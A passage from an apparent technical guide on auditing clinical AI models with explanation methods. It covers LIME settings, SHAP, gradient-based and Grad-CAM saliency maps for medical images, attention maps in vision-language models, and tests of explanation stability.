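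Widening LIME's kernel produces the same change gradually. With the formula above and binning off, the slope is +0.033 at a width of 0.5 mmol/L, about zero at 0.67 and −0.045 at 1.0. An auditor who chose a width of 0.67 might report that potassium has no effect.

The narrow line is closer to what the model does for this patient. Raising potassium to 4.5 adds five percentage points of risk, and lowering it to 3.5 leaves the risk unchanged. The wide line mostly reflects the steep part of the curve below 3.5. It could still look more plausible to a clinician, who knows that low potassium is dangerous.

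Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, found the same reversal in a random forest trained on simulated data with a wavy relationship. For one case, the slope was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and +0.64 at a width of 2. With very narrow kernels, so few copies carried any weight that the coefficients varied widely between runs. Kopper suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients.

Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *LIME*, calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with the method. He knows of no good way to find the best neighbourhood width, and advises trying several and seeing whether the explanations make sense. This is risky in an audit, because someone who adjusts the width until the explanation looks sensible is selecting for plausibility, which the audit is supposed to test against the model. It is safer to fix the width in advance and also report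 results for a few other widths.

The package's default width for tables is 0.75 × √d, where d is the number of inputs. Its kernel has 2σ² in the denominator where the original formula has σ², so a width copied from the 2016 paper gives distant copies more weight in the software. With binning on, the squared distance is the number of inputs whose bins differ. At the default width, a copy that differs from the patient on every input gets exp(−1 ÷ 1.125), or 41% of the weight of an exact match, however many inputs there are. A typical copy, which differs on three-quarters of the inputs, gets 51%.

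The default explanation is therefore much less local than the method's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when the kernel is wide, each coefficient is close to the model's average output for copies in the patient's bin minus its average output for the other copies. In the potassium example, a bin from 3.5 to 4.5 and equal weights on the seven values would give 0.117 − 0.338, or about −0.22. This coefficient reasonably indicates that the patient's potassium is in a low-risk range, but it doesn't show how a small change in potassium would affect the model's output.

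### Local R-squared

The package also scores the surrogate's fit with a local R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs across the weighted copies that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the weighted average for every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear surrogate, even close to the case, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

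In the potassium example, the line fitted to three points has an R-squared of 0.75, and the line fitted to seven has an R-squared of 0.28. The low value indicates that a straight line describes the model badly over that range. In models with many inputs, a low value can also mean that the effect of one input depends on another, which a linear model with one coefficient per input can't represent.

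A high value is less informative because, as Kopper points out, a small enough neighbourhood nearly always gives a good fit. For example, the line through just 4.0 and 4.5 fits perfectly and slopes up by 0.10, twice the slope of the three-point line, but the line through 3.5 and 4.0 also fits perfectly and is flat. The score measures agreement with the model on artificial copies, many of them unlike any real patient. A high score also does not mean that a rerun would give the same coefficients.

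LIME's surrogate can fit even an ordinary model only moderately well. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. With LIME's default binning turned off, the median local R-squared was 0.545, and about a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. Turning binning on raised the median to about 0.62, so the typical surrogate still missed more than a third of the variation in the forest's outputs.

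### What LIME recovers in simple cases

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model that is already understood. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) mathematically analyzed a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables, applied to linear models. They proved that, with enough perturbed copies, each LIME coefficient settles near a fixed value proportional to the input's true effect. Inputs that the model ignores get coefficients near zero.

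However, the constant of proportionality differs between inputs. In one test, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other inputs that it ignored. LIME correctly gave the ignored inputs zero, but it gave the first input about 11.4 and the second −4.1, although their effects are equally strong. When the researchers changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second input disappeared from the explanation while the first remained. They also showed that the surrogate's prediction for the case being explained is generally wrong, even when the model is linear.

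Their analysis of the default software found a similar problem with the bins. For a linear model, an input's coefficient depends on the gap between the average value in the patient's bin and the average value in the other bins. With five equal bins and a patient in the middle one, the bins above and below cancel out, so the coefficient is close to zero however strongly the model uses the input. With four bins, there is no middle bin, so the others don't cancel out and the coefficient is no longer close to zero. In a linear model, SHAP also gives zero to an input at its background average, but that zero comes from a stated comparison with the average, while LIME's can depend on the number of bins.

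These results support a limited use of LIME. It finds the right inputs in simple models unless the settings are unlucky, but a zero coefficient doesn't prove that the model doesn't use an input, and the relative sizes of the coefficients are not very reliable.

### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

Padmanabhan and colleagues also applied LIME to the heart-disease patient from their SHAP waterfall plot. LIME gave the type of chest pain only −0.02, although it had the largest negative SHAP value (−0.15), and gave the absence of angina during exercise −0.13. The slope of the electrocardiogram segment received 0.19 from LIME and 0.14 from SHAP.

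These three LIME values add up to +0.04, and the other two inputs in the plot had small effects in opposite directions. Anyone who added up the bars would think the patient was at slightly above-average risk, but the model's prediction was 19 percentage points below average. LIME's coefficients and intercept add up to the surrogate's prediction, which can differ from the model's, and the intercept is not the average risk. Auditors who need to divide a patient's risk into shares should use SHAP, which satisfies the sum rule.

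LIME usually takes less computation than KernelSHAP. By default, it runs the model 5,000 times to explain one patient's record, while KernelSHAP with 20 inputs and 100 background patients needs 208,800 runs. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining an image prediction took around ten minutes. For tree models, LIME does not have this advantage over TreeSHAP.

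LIME has at least as many settings to record as SHAP. The main defaults in the Python package are:

| Setting | Patient records | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Quartile bins | Quickshift superpixels |
| Source of altered values | Training-data statistics | Average colour of each patch |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of inputs) | 0.25 |
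| Surrogate | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |
| Parts displayed | Up to 10 | 5, positive only |

Ridge regression is least squares with the coefficients pulled slightly towards zero. An auditor should also record the package version, the random seed, the rule for selecting inputs and the local R-squared of each explanation. Recording "default settings" is not enough, because defaults differ between packages. An implementation from deel-ai, for example, defaults to 150 copies and a kernel width of 45. LIME also has many variants. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers SurvLIME for survival models and C-LIME for health-risk predictions from time series, among others.

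For a boosted-tree model of patient records, TreeSHAP is normally a better choice than LIME. LIME is more useful when an auditor can only send cases to a vendor's model and receive scores, and KernelSHAP would need too many queries. LIME also suits models whose inputs people can't interpret. A classifier of clinical notes may convert each word into hundreds of abstract numbers, but LIME can hide whole words and give each one a coefficient. Molnar similarly describes a model trained on mathematical combinations of survey answers, which LIME can explain using the original questions.

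## Drawing a saliency map for a medical image

Most saliency methods calculate gradients, so they need access to the network itself, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need only its outputs. The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates the gradients for all the pixels in one pass.

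Each map explains one score. A chest X-ray classifier that reports 14 findings has 14 maps for every patient, so the auditor has to state which finding a map is for. Most methods explain the raw class score, before the network converts it to a probability. If the probabilities must add up to 100%, the probability of pneumonia also rises when the score for another disease falls, so a map of the probability would mix the two effects.

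### From the plain gradient to SHAP on images

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the plain gradient. For a class score S and an image x, pixel i gets

M_i = |∂S/∂x_i|.

In a colour image, each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels. For small changes to the image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradients as its coefficients. The map therefore marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most, which may not be the pixels that produced the score. If a large white area has already pushed the score for fluid close to its maximum, making that area slightly whiter barely changes the score, so the gradients there are close to zero.

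Plain gradient maps also tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply while the image changes too little for a person to notice. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image n times and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of M(x + noise) over the n noisy copies.

In *SmoothGrad* (2017), noise of 10–20% of the image's brightness range usually worked well, and averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference. These settings were chosen by eye, however, and the paper acknowledged that the speckle might faithfully reflect what the network does. Averaging makes a map easier to read, but the paper only conjectured that it also makes the map more faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid brightness range, which introduces more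 noise into the map. X-rays are prone to this because they often have large black areas, and adding noise to a fully black pixel makes it darker than black about half the time.

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat region that defeats the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compared the image x with a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and averaged the gradients over the images in between:

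e_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the plain gradient is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the input. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

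These attributions obey the same kind of sum rule as SHAP values and add up to f(x) − f(x′). Software typically approximates the average with 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions add up to this difference and using more steps if they don't.

The baseline needs particular care in radiology. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, whatever its gradient. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always get zero, and very dark ones seldom stand out. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so such a map can miss a pneumothorax even if the classifier relies on the dark area itself. The straight path from the baseline to the image is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path and notes that other paths also satisfy the sum rule. A correct sum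 therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the baseline or the path was a good choice.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with many images drawn from the data. Their method, expected gradients, is

e_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i over random background images x′ and random points on the line from x′ to x.

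SHAP on images usually takes this form, because a 320 × 320 image has 102,400 pixels and far too many coalitions to run. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 50 background X-rays and 100 samples for each explanation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a version called GradientSHAP, which also adds noise to the image. GradientSHAP assumes that the model is roughly linear between the baseline and the image, and that the pixels are independent, although neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are far from independent.

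Expected gradients also divides credit by a different rule from the Shapley formula. Take a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. For inputs of 1 and 3, the output is 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither raises the output without the other. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. In an imaging paper, "SHAP" may also refer to hiding blocks of pixels, which the Python package can do and which Bilodeau and colleagues used for their image tests. Auditors should therefore name the estimator they used.

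### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score for position p is

f(x) − f(x with the square at p covered).

A positive score means that covering that part of the image lowers the output. This is easy to explain to a clinician, and it measures the model's actual behavior. But the method is slow. A 320 × 320 image needs 1,024 runs with a 10-pixel square that moves 10 pixels at a time.

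Covering one place at a time can also miss duplicated evidence. If an X-ray shows two masses and either is enough for a confident prediction, covering one changes little, so both may score near zero. The choice of fill matters too, as it does in LIME, because the model may respond to the grey square itself.

### Grad-CAM on four positions

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters. Each filter in a layer produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. The layer's channels together form a feature map. Grad-CAM scores the positions in the last feature map instead of the image's pixels.

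It developed from the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. Average pooling replaces each channel with its average, and the linear layer multiplies these averages by weights and adds a bias to get the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by using gradients in place of the weights. Write A_k(u) for the value of channel k at position u. Then

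a_k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A_k(u), and

Grad-CAM(u) = the sum over k of a_k × A_k(u), with negative totals set to zero.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has two channels with four positions each. It averages each channel, multiplies the averages by 2 and −1, and sums the results with a bias of 0.5. Both channels average 2, so the score is 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Raising one value in channel 1 by 1 raises that channel's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, so a₁ is 0.5. Likewise, a₂ is −0.25.

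| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.5 × channel 1 − 0.25 × channel 2 | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The software then stretches this small grid over the X-ray, giving a bright patch at the top left and a fainter one at the bottom right.

The grids behind real heat maps are coarse. The DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a convolutional network, turns a 320 × 320 pixel X-ray into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 channels, so each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels. If the X-ray shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell is 3.5 cm across. Radiologists call a spot in the lung a nodule only if it measures 3 cm or less, so a whole nodule can fit inside one cell. Interpolation between cells gives the heat map smooth contours, which can suggest more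 precision than it has. Each value in the grid also depends on a wider area of the X-ray than its cell covers, so a chest drain could cause the heat that appears beside it.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers were worse at distinguishing between classes. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers from their networks to get a finer final grid. This improved localisation but required retraining, so an auditor who did the same would no longer be explaining the original model.

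### Why the map is not a second opinion

For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, there is an exact relation between the class activation map and the score. Let N be the number of positions, w_k the weight of channel k, and b the bias. The score is

S = b + sum over k of w_k × (1/N) × sum over u of A_k(u).

The class activation map at position u is M(u) = sum over k of w_k × A_k(u). Adding it up over all positions and swapping the order of the two sums gives

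sum over u of M(u) = sum over k of w_k × sum over u of A_k(u) = N × (S − b).

In the example, the class activation map is 8, −1, −2 and 3. These values add up to 8, which is 4 × (2.5 − 0.5).

Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map in such a network. The gradient of the score with respect to every value in channel k is w_k/N, so Grad-CAM is the class activation map divided by N, with the negative values removed. Chapagai and colleagues computed both maps for eight X-rays. After rescaling, the maps differed by less than 0.00002, compared with a peak value of about 31.

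The class activation map uses the same channels and weights as the model's score and adds up to the same total, so it can't provide an independent second opinion, as a radiologist who reads the X-ray afresh can. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score. If the model is confidently wrong about pneumonia, the map must contain strong evidence for pneumonia somewhere.

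The map does add information about location. Swapping the top-left and bottom-right values in both channels would leave the score at 2.5 but move the brightest patch to the other corner. An auditor can use the map to look for bright patches over suspicious objects, such as a chest drain or a printed marker. A bright patch over the lung is weaker evidence, because a pattern in the lung can also cause a false alarm. In tests at three sites, Chapagai and colleagues found that the concentration of heat in the chest was a poor indicator of whether a positive finding was correct.

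The identity does not hold for every network. If several layers separate the feature map from the score, the gradient can vary between positions, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards that variation. The HiResCAM variant instead multiplies each value by its own gradient. With either method, the map comes from the same network as the prediction, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

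### What the heat map leaves out

A heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In the four-position example, the final column doesn't show what pattern channel 1 detects. Heat over the heart could mean that the classifier responded to the heart's size, a calcified valve or a pacemaker wire.

A saliency map may also omit evidence against a finding. Grad-CAM removed it from two of the four positions. At the bottom right, channel 1 contributed 1.5 and channel 2 subtracted 0.75, but the map shows only the remaining 0.75. The plain gradient map uses absolute values, so a pixel that would lower the score looks the same as one that would raise it. Integrated Gradients keeps the signs. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the edges of lesions in one retinal image got positive attributions and the interiors got negative ones. A map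 without signs would have highlighted the entire lesion. Even with methods that keep signs, researchers sometimes display only the positive part, as Chapagai and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP.

How a saliency map looks depends heavily on how the software displays it. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels could make the rest of a map almost entirely black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. They also warned that multiplying the gradients by the image can add sharp edges from the image to the map, even where the gradients have none. A rib or the border of the heart could therefore look important.

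A threshold can remove a whole region from the map. In the four-position example, the bottom-right value is 37.5% of the maximum, so it stays visible at the cut-offs that Selvaraju (15%) and Zhou (20%) used to draw boxes around objects, but disappears at 50%.

Software often scales each map to its own maximum, so weak evidence can look as bright as strong evidence. Even a finding that gets a very low score from the classifier can have a bright red spot on its map. An auditor comparing patients should use one colour scale for all of them, show the classifier's score beside each map, and fix the threshold before looking at any results.

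### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a process called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Many of these models also have a class token, which gathers information from the patches, and they compute the final score from that token alone.

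The vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained splits each image into 400 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so its grid is finer than the DenseNet's. To apply Grad-CAM, they treated the patches as positions and the 768 numbers in each token as channels. They used the tokens from just before the last attention step, because after that step only the class token affects the score and the gradients for the patches are zero. The pooling identity does not apply, because the score does not come from an average over the patches.

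Attention itself provides another kind of map. The simplest shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout combines all the layers by multiplying their attention matrices:

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1,

where Â is a layer's attention matrix, averaged with an identity matrix because each token also carries its own content forward. The row of R for the class token gives the map. No class score appears in this formula, so the map is the same whether the auditor asks about a malignant tumour or a normal breast. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients of the chosen score to make the map specific to one class.

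Researchers disagree about which method suits transformers best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a breast MRI classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and attention rollout on a small transformer that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. Both studies hid image patches in order of importance on the map and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. A lower score is better, but scores can't be compared between the two studies.

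| Order of hiding patches | Breast MRI | Semiconductor wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.492 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM beat rollout on the MRI scans but did no better than chance on the wafers. The choice of layer could explain some of this difference, since Grad-CAM can fail if the software takes the patch tokens too late in the network. Access to the class score also matters. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, putting it behind rollout. Their classifier was only 57% accurate, and they caution that the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

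Other medical results mostly favour Grad-CAM. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM gave more focused maps than gradient attention rollout for blood cells and breast ultrasound. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods on ten medical datasets. Grad-CAM came first overall for a standard vision transformer but only fourth for a convolutional network, and SmoothGrad came last for the transformer. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, occlusion came first. Chapagai and colleagues, however, relied on LIME and SHAP for their transformer, because those two agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with Grad-CAM. Because these results differ so much, an auditor should not choose a method for a transformer because it worked on a convolutional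 network, and should run occlusion alongside whichever method they choose.

Newer methods try to restore the evidence against a class. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, which keeps negative as well as positive contributions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, BiCAM scored 0.382 overall in a patch-removal test, compared with 0.369 for the next-best method and 0.269 for attention rollout. It beat the next-best method only because it was better at identifying the patches that mattered least, and it was slightly worse at finding the ones that mattered most.

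### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models take in an image and text together, and many answer questions in words, so the auditor has to decide which output to explain. It could be the word "cardiomegaly" in a report, or the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no". Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to captions and answers in 2016. According to *MEDIC-AD* (2026), recent models commonly use attention between words and image regions, or activations linked to a particular word.

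Some methods add medical knowledge to the map. *MATEX* (Imran, Lee and Lee, 2026) combines attention rollout and gradients with spatial priors based on the text, and reports that the resulting maps match expert annotations better than those of an earlier method. Such priors are a drawback in an audit because they can shift heat towards the anatomy that the text mentions, making the map look plausible even when the model used something else.

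Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention maps identify the parts of a chest X-ray that affect a model's answer. To make each map, they averaged the attention from the last text token to the image tokens over several layers. In MedGemma, a medical model, the image tokens form a 16 × 16 grid. To test the map, they covered one patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the margin between the possible answers changed. If the map were faithful, covering patches with more attention should have changed the margin more.

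The attention maps did not match the occlusion results. The rank correlation between them, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.10 for MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's was +0.06. Such small values with changing signs suggest that attention is nearly useless as a guide to what matters, rather than consistently misleading. Integrated Gradients did no better on MedGemma. The occlusion results are an imperfect standard, though, because covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the image.

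A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the positive correlation to a match between two very weak signals. A heat map for such a model would suggest that it had based its answer on an X-ray it had hardly used. Before drawing a map for any model that takes both images and text, an auditor should therefore remove the image and count how many answers change.

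## Checking that the explanation is stable

KernelSHAP, LIME and some saliency methods draw random samples, and every method depends on settings that another auditor might reasonably choose differently. Before interpreting an explanation, an auditor should find out how much it varies when nothing important has changed. Five tests measure this, each by changing only one thing.

| Change | What it tests | What a large difference points to |
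|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Sampling noise | The explainer |
| New sample of background patients | Dependence on the particular patients in the sample | The explainer |
| Small change to the input | Sensitivity to measurement error | The explainer or the model |
| Retrained model | Dependence on one training run | The model, if the explainer's noise is small |
| Second explanation method | Dependence on one method's assumptions | The explainer |

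Reruns come first because the results of the other tests have to be compared with the variation between reruns. If two runs for the same patient differ by one percentage point, a one-point difference after retraining is no evidence that the model changed.

Rerunning TreeSHAP or Grad-CAM on the same inputs gives the same output because neither method samples. An auditor can still test their stability by giving interventional TreeSHAP a new background sample or altering the input image for Grad-CAM. Fixing the seed of KernelSHAP or LIME makes the output reproducible, but it also hides how much the output varies between seeds.

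### Measuring the difference between two explanations

Suppose two SHAP runs for one sepsis patient give these values, in percentage points of risk:

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Age | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Creatinine | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Heart rate | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Platelets | 2.8 | 3.0 |

No value changes by more than 0.2 points between the two runs, and both columns have the same total. The Euclidean distance between them is only 0.4 points. But a clinician shown the top three inputs would see "lactate, age, creatinine" after the first run and "lactate, heart rate, platelets" after the second.

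The top-k Jaccard distance measures this kind of change:

distance = 1 − (number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ number of inputs in either list).

The two lists contain five distinct inputs and share one, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With three inputs per list, the only possible distances are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, for zero, one, two or three replaced inputs.

Jaccard distance ignores order within the list. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account and gives more weight to the top. Let A_m be the share of inputs that the two rankings have in common among their first m, and let d be the number of inputs. Then

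RBO = (1 − p) × [A_1 + p × A_2 + … + p^(d−1) × A_d] + p^d × A_d,

where p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. Hwang and colleagues use p = 1 − 1/d, which is 0.8 for five inputs. In the example, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, so RBO is 0.81 and the distance, 1 − RBO, is 0.19. If run 2 had instead only swapped lactate and age, the RBO distance would be 0.20 and the top-three Jaccard distance would be zero. An auditor who wants to know whether the leading input is secure therefore needs more than the Jaccard distance.

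### Reruns and new background data

Hwang and colleagues applied these measures to SHAP on four main datasets. The clinical one, Diabetes, has eight inputs for each of 392 women of Pima heritage. The others cover income and credit. For each test case, the researchers computed five KernelSHAP explanations of the same trained model, each with a new sample of 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs.

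The explanations looked stable when measured by numerical distance, since almost no pair differed by more than a reference level that the researchers derived from randomly generated attributions. The rankings were much less stable. For a neural network designed for tabular data, the set of top three inputs changed in 30% of comparisons on Diabetes, 24% on census income, 28% on a small credit dataset and 49% on a larger one. The changes on Diabetes must come from the background rows, because eight inputs have only 256 coalitions and KernelSHAP evaluated all of them.

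The changes often affected only the lower places in the ranking. The leading input changed at least once in five runs for 11% of the Diabetes test patients, but for 68% of applicants in the larger credit dataset. Explanations were also unstable on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 inputs, where each explanation scored only ten. The leading input changed for more than half of the patients, and the top-three sets differed in about 80% of comparisons.

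A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Explanations generally varied more for predictions between 40% and 60% than for those above 90% or below 10%. But inputs also changed rank in explanations of confident predictions, and in the larger credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. In the smaller dataset, a model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, yet no input ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth. When many inputs have small, similar attribution values, slight noise is enough to reorder them.

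Using more background rows usually makes explanations more stable. In the larger credit dataset, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of comparisons with a changed top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training patients cut that share to about zero. In the small credit dataset, which has 16 inputs, 9–13% of comparisons still differed with the full background because KernelSHAP also had to sample coalitions. Its seed setting did not control that sampling, so recording a seed may not be enough to reproduce a result.

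### Small changes to the input

A laboratory that measures the same blood sample twice will get slightly different results. An auditor can simulate this by drawing new values within the laboratory's stated error, such as potassium between 3.9 and 4.1 for a measured 4.0, and recomputing both the prediction and the explanation. LIME's default bins can make its explanations sensitive to these small differences. If the top bin for creatinine starts at 1.3 mg/dL, measurements of 1.29 and 1.31 produce explanations about different ranges.

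Preprocessing can change an input more than measurement error does. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from census data, then rounded people's ages into three, five or ten groups before giving them to the forest. The three-group version recorded everyone under about 41 as 29. Patel compared the resulting changes in the explanations with a noise floor, which is how much they changed when the explainer was rerun on unrounded ages.

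SHAP's value for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six versions. In the most extreme version, the typical change was 2.2 percentage points, 59 times the floor. LIME's coefficient changed by more than its own noise floor in only two versions, both with three age groups. Someone who compared single LIME runs without measuring the noise might have reported an effect in all six.

The top three inputs, however, were usually the same before and after rounding, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse, with rankings that changed even though the values barely moved. An auditor should therefore report how stable both the values and the rankings are, and give priority to whichever the clinicians will use.

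LIME's smaller response doesn't make it more stable than SHAP. Its age coefficient, as a share of total attribution, varied about five times as much between reruns as SHAP's age value did. Patel also shows that rounding gives the forest a different input, so the explanation could legitimately change. Under the sum rule, SHAP values must add up to the gap between prediction and baseline, so they have to reflect any change in that gap, while LIME's intercept can absorb it.

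The equivalent test for images is to degrade them in ways that happen in practice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues reduced contrast, applied JPEG compression and added speckle noise to skin, retinal and chest images. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, to compare the heat maps from before and after these changes.

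Reducing the contrast of skin images lowered the accuracy of four convolutional networks by at most one percentage point. On ResNet-50, the similarity between the maps before and after the change was 0.92 for Grad-CAM and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. On ConvNeXt the order reversed, with 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. An auditor therefore can't rely on a general ranking of methods by stability and has to test them on the model being audited.

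The JPEG compression results are harder to interpret. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, and the similarity of its Grad-CAM maps was 0.71. Since the network itself responded differently to the compressed images, a faithful map should have changed too. Repetto and colleagues' contrast results are therefore better evidence about the explainers. Even in the contrast tests, though, the network may have used different evidence when its prediction stayed the same.

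### Retraining the model

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the cases, so two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. To separate this effect from the explainer's own randomness, Hwang and colleagues changed the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then changed the explainer's seed with the model fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on the two small datasets, including Diabetes, but less on the two large ones.

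For a small clinical dataset, much of the variation would therefore remain even with a larger background sample. How much this matters depends on the claim. A hospital that will use one trained model can explain that model, even if another training run would have produced a different one. But if the explanation changes with every training run, it is poor evidence about the disease, and the audit won't apply to the vendor's next update.

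Two models can differ less than their explanations suggest. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared models of house prices and wine quality whose errors were within 15% of the best. The top input according to SHAP differed in 10–12% of comparisons between two models. The researchers then shifted those top inputs. If the differences were real, each model should have reacted more strongly to its own top input than the other model did. This did not happen in 66% of the disagreements on wine and 76% on houses.

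Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of the differences came from the explainer. Their test is inconclusive because SHAP compares a case with background data rather than measuring the response to a fixed shift. LIME ranked the same input first for nearly every pair of models. Either one input dominated, or LIME missed differences between the models.

Which network has the most stable heat maps can depend on the explainer. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays. They compared heat maps from an early stage, when only the last part of each network was learning, with heat maps made after further training of the earlier layers. They used two variants of Grad-CAM on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Each score is the area marked at both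 stages divided by the area marked at either stage, so 1 means no change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears to be the most stable network when tested with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when tested with Grad-CAM++. A developer could make InceptionV3 look better by reporting only LayerCAM. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim of stability must name the explanation method. But ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the ranking did not depend entirely on the method. The networks also became more accurate between the two stages, and some of the change in their explanations probably reflects what they learned.

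Changing the mix of patients in the training data is a stronger test than changing the seed. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* did this with lung-cancer models trained on primary-care records. LIME's top-ten lists most resembled those of a model trained on equal numbers of cases and controls when 40% of the training patients had cancer, and the resemblance weakened as that share fell. Developers often balance their data to help a model learn a rare disease, so an auditor should explain the version that the hospital will use.

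### Trying a second method

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In Krishna's study, 84% of practitioners said they had come across conflicting explanations, and there was no agreed way to resolve the conflicts.

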